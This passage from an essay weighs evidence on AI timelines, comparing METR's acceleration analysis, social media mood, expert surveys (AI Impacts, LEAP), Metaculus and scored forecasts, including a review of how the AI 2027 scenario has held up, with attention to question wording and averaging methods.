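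This would also explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests other explanations, such as Anthropic tuning its models less closely to benchmarks. It also accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but it disagrees with nostalgebraist about why progress has stayed fast since then. Its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so readers who accept its view on this point are deferring to its judgment without seeing the evidence.

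dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the trend lines. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, so the dispute is over how much faster the trend became. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models. If so, the graph contains fewer independent points than it seems to, which is the same fault as counting reposts.

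Evidence from a second company would help more than another analysis of Anthropic's. On November 24 METR published an analysis of OpenAI data in which pretraining also appeared to accelerate. gw replied with an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then released two years of human research progress at once, using accumulated computing power. gw doesn't insist that this is true, only that METR should have included it and needed to show that another explanation was better.

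Suppose a reader thinks a result like METR's would have a 60% chance of appearing if AI were driving the acceleration, and a 30% chance if Anthropic were instead catching up on reasoning training. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if she had put the chance that AI was already driving progress at 20%, she should raise it to 33%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) is more useful than another restatement of METR's number because he drew his own, different conclusions from the same report. He moved strongly toward expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating after that. He thinks researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, and he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

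### Whether the mood led the measures

Online mood may reflect AI progress sooner than the indices do, which is an objection to treating the indices as the standard for judging it. The best case for this is the December wave, when programmers were saying that agents worked before METR had scored Opus 4.6, before Epoch's April analysis, and before most of the surge in revenue. METR now dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, and users of Opus 4.5 were among the first outsiders to notice it. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that people inside the AI companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short, and he wonders why anyone needed METR to confirm it.

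This is partly right, but users were ahead only of the published measurements. Within days of a release, they could find out what a model could do, while evaluators took weeks or months. They had no such advantage on unreleased models or the future pace of research. METR treats that October as the start of Anthropic's acceleration, yet in the same month Karpathy predicted another decade and the mood was near its lowest. The insiders' rooftop statements are hard to use as evidence because many of the same people would have been optimistic in a slow year too.

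Mood can also affect some of the measures people use to check it. Excited companies buy subscriptions, and investors who read excited posts pay for more computing power, which makes the next models better. Revenue is a good test of whether customers find AI useful, but some of the first year's revenue comes from customers who bought out of excitement and may not renew. Time horizons and benchmark scores are less affected by mood, though companies train their models with benchmarks in mind.

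The record is too short to show how reliable the mood is. Online opinion was gloomy in late 2024, excited in early 2025, gloomy in autumn 2025 and excited from that December. Measured progress was fast during all four episodes, so the mood was right about the current pace twice, as often as a coin toss would be on average. Even if the episodes were independent, the true rate at which online opinion turns optimistic during fast progress could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. They weren't independent, because many of the same people took part in all of them.

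The larger gap in the evidence is that Epoch's index shows no slow period since 2022. A likelihood ratio for online excitement depends on how often people are excited when progress is slow as well as when it is fast, and more episodes from fast periods wouldn't supply the missing rate.

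## Structured surveys and forecasting platforms: how they ask and what they say

A reader can also compare her feed with the dates from structured surveys and forecasting platforms. For AI timelines, people mostly quote AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and Metaculus. Their dates for something like AGI range from 2033 to 2116. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but a surprising amount comes from wording and arithmetic.

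### Writing to everyone who published

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered.

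This avoids several faults of a social media feed. People get on the list by publishing a paper, whatever they think about AGI, and each person counts once, as at the Summit. They answer alone through a private link, and the organizers publish the results anonymously, so no employer or follower can reward or punish an answer.

A structured survey doesn't remove selective responding. In the survey by Grace's team, 85% of the researchers contacted didn't reply. If half of those who answered expect some milestone before 2050, they make up only 7.5% of everyone contacted, so the share of the whole group who expect it could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

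The team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". A $50 reward clearly raised the response rate in a trial, so the team offered it to everyone, and they sent several reminders. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the response rate with that of another recent survey of AI researchers, which was larger but got only 4%.

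Grace's team also looked for signs of bias. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because of its content. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expected machines to outperform people 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date. Only about one in ten respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts can have had a limited effect on the results.

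Most of these checks respond to criticism of the survey's figures on human extinction, and nobody can check the opinions of people who didn't reply. Still, the measurable gaps in response rate are small, with the largest group replying about one and a half times as often as the smallest. If researchers who expect early dates were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the rest, and made up 50% of respondents, they would be 40% of all researchers. If they were ten times as likely to reply, matching the posting ratio in the earlier feed example, they would be 9%.

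### Two wordings, seventeen years apart

Grace's main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The 2047 figure combines answers from two random halves of the sample, which were asked differently worded questions. One half gave the number of years until the chance of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and her colleagues don't know which wording gives better forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

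Another 774 respondents estimated when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, meaning machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. This is very odd, because jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The 2016 and 2022 rounds also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

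The researchers who ran the survey can't explain why the jobs and tasks questions got different answers. Before answering the jobs question, people had forecast when AI could take over four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may have made full automation feel remote. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have taken "automation" to mean that businesses had actually replaced their workers. The most common answers for the last job to be automated were in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions against 56 for healthcare, so many of the AI researchers surveyed seem to have named work much like their own.

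People can quote the same survey to show that experts expect AGI fairly soon, in 2047, or much later, in 2116. The two dates answer different questions, so a reader who sees either one in her feed needs to know which question it answers.

### How the arithmetic moves the date

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to these points to fill in the years between and beyond. They average all respondents' curves for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

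Both steps involve choices. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task. The averaging matters more. Here are three invented researchers' chances that AGI will have arrived by four dates:

| | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 80% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 25% | 45% | 75% |
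| Researcher C | 5% | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Average | 32% | 45% | 60% | 82% |
| Median | 10% | 25% | 45% | 75% |

If we draw straight lines between the dates, the average reaches 50% in about 2050 and the median in about 2067. One very confident person, A, has pulled the group's date 17 years earlier. An average reflects how sure people are, which is useful if A knows something the others don't, while a median stops a few extreme answers from deciding the result.

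Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the survey answers by pooling the tasks question with the jobs question and reporting the median expert's view. This gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The survey's headline result was 50% by 2047, and the difference arises partly because the pooled result includes the later dates from the jobs question. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%.

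Adamczewski would prefer that people not quote a single year. For a short summary, he recommends giving two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates.

The experts seem to underestimate this spread. Of the 671 who said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". AI researchers can misjudge what their own field thinks, so an outsider reading their posts is unlikely to do better.

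### What changed between rounds

AI Impacts has kept its survey wording almost the same, so changes between rounds are easier to trust than any one date. The forecast date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

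ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and were real evidence about AI, so a jump was reasonable. Its size is harder to justify from the respondents' own detailed forecasts. Both rounds covered 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and the dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. The date for machines doing everything was further away and had more room to move, but the expected wait still fell by about a third. Many researchers may have changed their general sense of how AI was going much more than their view of what it would be able to do next, as also happens when a mood spreads through a social media feed.

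AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* gives the results of the 2024 round. The project still described those results as coming soon in October 2025 and published them only in 2026. The RAND review, written in early 2026, still used the October 2023 answers as the latest large expert survey.

That delay matters because the field moves fast. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. The 2047 forecast also comes from people who had never used a reasoning model when they answered.

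### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is much quicker. It began in June 2025, and the institute plans to survey it monthly for three years. At its launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the US population.

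The institute chose the experts, so nobody could join just because they were excited or annoyed about AI, but the panel depends on its judgment about who counts as an expert. More than a third of the panel works on policy, and only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Someone who thinks the people building the strongest models know the most would have chosen a different panel, as would someone who thinks those people have the most to gain from hype.

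LEAP has other strengths that a social media feed lacks. In the first three waves, panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), prints the survey questions in an appendix. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can also distinguish a change of opinion from a change in who responded, which nobody watching X between 2020 and 2024 could do.

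In Wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. The body of the institute's post defines AGI as matching a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote defines it as matching "the top human performance". The second standard is considerably harder to meet, so readers who want to use the date should check the original question.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

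People usually quote the 2050 date without the condition "assuming it did". Including the 80% chance that AGI happens at all lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and by 2065 from 75% to 60%. AGI then becomes more likely than not around 2057. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of separate answers, but the published date is clearly several years too early to compare with an ordinary 50% date.

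### When the panel is the referee

The institute asked panelists for the chance that more than half of the LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed, not for the chance that it would exist. Forecasters often use questions of this kind when no neutral test is available, and the answers are easy to misreport.

This happened with one of the first LEAP questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists to forecast how many of their colleagues would say that each description fitted best. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal objected that the experts had not given that probability.

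Suppose Ada is certain that AI in 2030 will be impressive but patchy, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid progress while the rest choose something milder. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will call it rapid, and that otherwise none will. Both write down 23% as the expected share of panelists who will choose rapid progress, even though Ada thinks there is no chance that most of them will. The average of their answers is also 23%, and readers can't tell from it how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is.

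The institute accepted the point. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's EA Forum announcement, both the report and the announcement now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal could find the mistake because the institute had published the exact wording, which readers don't have for a post that says "most experts think AGI is close".

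The AGI question in Wave 8 has this problem in a milder form. It asks about a majority, which will either agree or not, so 80% is a true probability, but it is the probability that panelists will hold an opinion. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, and who thinks the panel's more doubtful members will take three years to agree that it has arrived, should answer 2038. The panel also has funding plans for only about three more years, while the typical forecast is 2050, so the panel may not exist by then, and in practice nobody will ever score most of these answers.

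### Metaculus: a crowd that can see itself

Anyone can join Metaculus and forecast. On a question about a date, each user enters a probability distribution over the years, and the site combines these into a community forecast by taking a median that gives more weight to recent entries. The site usually hides this forecast for a short time after a question opens. After that, users can see it before entering their own, and the community forecasts on the AGI questions have been visible for years.

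Users who see the crowd's date before entering their own may herd toward it, but this affects the median less than one might expect. Suppose the site shows a median of 2033 and a new user, Nadia, privately thinks 2045. Out of respect for the crowd, she enters 2039. A median depends only on how many people are on each side of it, so her 2039 moves it as much as 2045 would have. Herding seriously distorts the median only when people enter the crowd's own number, which keeps the date where it is.

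However, the halfway movers bunch together around 2033, which makes the crowd look surer than its members are. The tightness of a Metaculus cluster is therefore weaker evidence than its middle.

Users of forecasting platforms choose which questions to answer, as people choose what to post, and those who forecast AGI dates probably find AGI more plausible than those who forecast elections. Scoring should discourage careless answers, but a user who forecasts AGI for 2040 may wait 14 years for a score.

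Metaculus settles its AGI questions with checklists instead of a panel. An easier question covers "weakly general" AI and a harder one covers the first general AI system. For the harder one, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges using text, images and sound, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car, and reach set scores on tests of knowledge and programming. This leaves much less to opinion than LEAP's question does, but a system that almost nobody would call general might meet every requirement, or the question might stay open for years because nobody had run the two-hour test.

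The crowd's forecast at the end of 2025 was November 2033, which followed a large long-run shift toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on questions of this kind fell from 50 years to about five, even for versions that include a robotics test.

### The dates side by side

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
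| 774 AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | End of 2025 | One system passes a demanding checklist | November 2033 |
| 59 Summit attendees | February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of 2025's roles, including physical ones | 2033 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI on sale outdoes top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
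| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Six AI Futures Project forecasters (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Matching dates in the table are easy to misread. Two rows give 2047, but for different events, and one is an unconditional date that researchers gave in 2023 while the other is a conditional date that superforecasters gave in 2026. Metaculus and the Summit both give 2033, but they also asked about different things, and both samples were people with a strong interest in AI.

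### Why 2033 and not 2050

The LEAP experts answered within three months after the Summit attendees, when online opinion was more excited, so timing can't explain why the LEAP date was 17 years later. The like-for-like gap is wider, because the Summit asked for a plain 50% date and the LEAP answers imply one around 2057.

Each definition is stricter than the other in some ways. Only the Summit's included physical work, and it required machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. But LEAP's requires AI to cover every non-physical occupation instead of 90% of roles, beat a 90th-percentile professional, and be on sale. Most of the panel must also have noticed.

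Dropping physical work would move the Summit's date from 2033 to between 2030 and 2032, by one attendee's estimate. As a guess, LEAP's higher bar might add two to six years, and waiting for a majority of panelists to agree might add one or two. The Summit attendees' date on LEAP's definition would then be 2033 to 2040, still 17 to 24 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date. So differences in definition might account for as much as a third of the like-for-like gap, or none of it, and most of the gap comes from who was in the sample.

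The least reliable part of that sum is the allowance for a higher bar. AI Impacts found a 69-year gap between the dates people gave for two definitions that should have meant nearly the same thing, so people's dates don't change with wording in any orderly way. Only an experiment in which each group answered the other's question would settle how large the allowance should be.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, compared US adults with Anthropic's staff. By 2030, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, so the odds of expecting that discovery are 16 times as high among the staff. Over half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, against 5% of US workers. Some of the gap must exist because staff see models before the public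 does, and some because people who expect little from AI seldom apply for jobs there.

Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 showed a similar divide. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that university researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, although both groups thought that AI might one day improve itself.

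LEAP's results seem to contradict this. In the first three waves, the institute compared many forecasts from its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But most of LEAP's industry members don't work at the leading labs, and a panel of invited, well-established experts leaves out most people with extreme views in either direction. The divide in timelines is probably between a few places where people are convinced that AGI is near, including Anthropic and the AI safety world, and nearly everyone else, rather than between professions.

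LEAP's broader panel isn't necessarily a neutral standard for judging which forecasts are right. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than any other group, and that experts had underestimated it too.

### Panelists have feeds too

Sarma and colleagues find it encouraging that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they describe these methods as independent. The methods are different, but the people making the forecasts follow the same news. Metaculus users lengthened their timelines in 2025 when people on social media did, and the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their forecast 13 years earlier in the year when ChatGPT brought AI wide attention. If the errors of AI Impacts' respondents, LEAP's experts and Metaculus's users have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the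 three groups together provide as much evidence as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent sources.

The survey designers also have personal links to some of the forecasters whose dates circulate in AI safety feeds. Grace and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt for their help, and the RAND team thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. These forecasters didn't choose the respondents or supply the answers, so the links matter less than they would in a newsletter, but the designers are not outsiders to the debate.

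Some evidence suggests that the surveys don't simply repeat online opinion. Most of the AI authors surveyed had no special interest in smarter-than-human machines, so they probably weren't reading arguments about AGI dates every week. That makes them more independent but also less informed, like players in the urn experiment who had barely looked at their ball.

LEAP's panel has also been steadier than online opinion. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between the two surveys, online opinion swung from gloom over GPT-5 to panic over METR's graph. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters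 of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. This steadiness is useful only if panelists are paying attention, and even a monthly survey can fall behind events. The Wave 8 experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Barnett's test of whether a second opinion was predictable applies here too. A reader whose feed expects AGI by 2028 could not have guessed LEAP's date of 2050 from that feed, so the survey gives her new information. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while she began with 20% for the next two or three years. If she gives the panel any weight, she should lower her estimate. A reader whose feed dismisses AGI as marketing gets new information in the other direction, because the same experts think there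 is an 80% chance that most of them will eventually agree it has arrived.

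## Scored forecasts: which groups came closest

Nobody can check yet whether AGI will arrive in 2028, as people in a reader's feed might expect, or in 2050, as survey respondents might. But people in both groups have also forecast nearer things, such as test scores and company revenue, and enough of these forecasts have come due to compare the groups' accuracy.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

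| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results weren't independent, because they all depended on language models improving faster than most people expected in 2022, so the comparison is closer to a single test with a ratio of two to four. If the results had been independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the specialists had better judgement.

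Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

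In both fields, the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for climate. The AI specialists were different people from the climate specialists, and they may well have understood something the superforecasters missed. But we can't tell from their AI forecasts alone whether they knew more or just shared an enthusiasm for their subject.

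Two rules that need no judgement, predicting no change and extending the current trend, also did well, and individual participants didn't beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so identifying the best short-term forecasters may not help us find the right AGI date.

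### An online crowd with exact questions

The fairest test of online opinion is a survey the AI Digest opened in December 2024, which asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results. The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter, so they were self-selected, much like people who post online. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents were roughly the same kind of people who post short timelines online, but each answered the same questions and was counted once.

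| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
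| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record on benchmarks. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it 81% of the time on average, although only about four in ten respondents gave one. The crowd's Cybench forecast was far off. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The revenue ranges also did worse, containing the answer only 58% of the time.

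The survey's 40% forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but this was partly luck, because it pooled early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced o3, which jumped to about 25% on the test, while the survey was open. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median from those who answered afterward was about 10% too high.

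Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they weren't more accurate. On the AI research benchmarks, their average score was −0.014, against +0.059 for people with later dates, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.39). So the survey gives some reason to trust this crowd about next year's test scores, but no reason to trust its members with short timelines more than those with long ones. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

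### What the expert panel expected

The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters began answering in mid-2025, when benchmarks already showed faster progress. Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts, including his own, with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026; most panelists were lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
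| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average was well below that | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by a model released in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

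FrontierMath allows a nearly direct comparison between an online crowd and a panel picked by an institute. In December 2024 and soon after, the AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than half a year later, with more evidence, a panelist more optimistic than most expected 32% by the end of 2026. The online crowd was right, and the panel's forecast was too slow by more than a year. This is the best single result in the record for a community with short timelines.

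Todd attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between it and the older one. He also misjudged how steady progress shows up in test scores. On the scale he had in mind, a rise from 2% to 4% counts the same as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who always adds two points falls further behind each time.

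Not all of the panel's errors had the same cause as a late AGI date. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The order of the groups also varied. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in the spring of 2026 the median superforecaster expected an AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. The public's median was 2037.

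### The Millennium problem

The largest miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions with a $1 million prize for each. When OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, several groups had already forecast when AI would manage such a thing:

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI authors | December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 |
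| Traders in a small online prediction market | July 2025 | 55% chance in 2025–2029 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | On joining LEAP | 7% by December 2027 |

Todd reports that the AI authors' forecast of 30 years was off by about 28. They were specialists answering anonymously, and the survey design kept out the enthusiasts who fill social media feeds, yet they did worse than a small crowd of traders. The market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, presumably attracted people who already found the idea plausible. Its traders gave an AI solution before 2030 nearly three times the probability that LEAP's experts did, although the LEAP question was easier to satisfy because it also counted AI that substantially assisted.

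Question wording explains a little of the spread. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Some LEAP panelists gave low numbers because the prize rules require waiting at least two years after publication. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records that others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or believed that current kinds of AI could never produce the necessary ideas.

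Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a single remark. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems within "a year or year and a half". People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. A rival company produced a solution about 20 months after the remark. Like the rumor that Gaensbauer traced to the same man in 2018, the remark was one source however many people repeated it. It was still a good source, and a forecaster who ignored insiders because they had an interest in the outcome would have scored much worse on this question.

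### Company leaders, late and early

Company leaders have a worse reputation than this suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The only hit was the forecast of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

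Todd nevertheless concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. He thinks anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The two verdicts differ mainly because the Ledger treats a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, while Todd considers how late it was. The size of the error matters more to a reader choosing whom to believe about AGI, but a scorer who allows extra time must set a limit, because otherwise no prediction could be counted as wrong.

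Todd's allowance, a factor of one to three, comes from short forecasts, and nobody knows if it works for longer ones. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI was three to five years away. Applying the same factor to his estimate would put the date between 2028 and 2040. That range includes Metaculus's date and the Summit's, and LEAP's experts would put roughly a fifth of their probability on 2040 or earlier.

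Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as the least accurate, followed by AI experts. All three groups expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders expected slightly faster progress. He counts the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But the groups didn't all answer the same questions. The panelists gave numbers for particular tests, while the leaders made remarks in interviews and essays, which a grader has to interpret.

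### How *AI 2027* has held up

The *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a scored version of the short-timeline views common online. One forum reader found it unsurprising when it came out, because it seemed to reflect what much of AI Twitter already expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often too vague, and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, which gave critics many specific claims to check.

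They have also checked it themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, meaning that what it fitted into 65 days had taken 100. They later raised this to about 75%. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%. Some of the individual results were:

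| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The single percentage depends on many grading choices. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, but averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. METR's time horizon at 80% success was on pace compared with a typical run of the group's original model, but at 66% of the pace compared with the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. In August the graders dropped some of the older benchmark and computing predictions. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores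 and data-center construction. The estimated speedup of software work from AI, a measure closer to real usefulness, had reached only 17% of the predicted value. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

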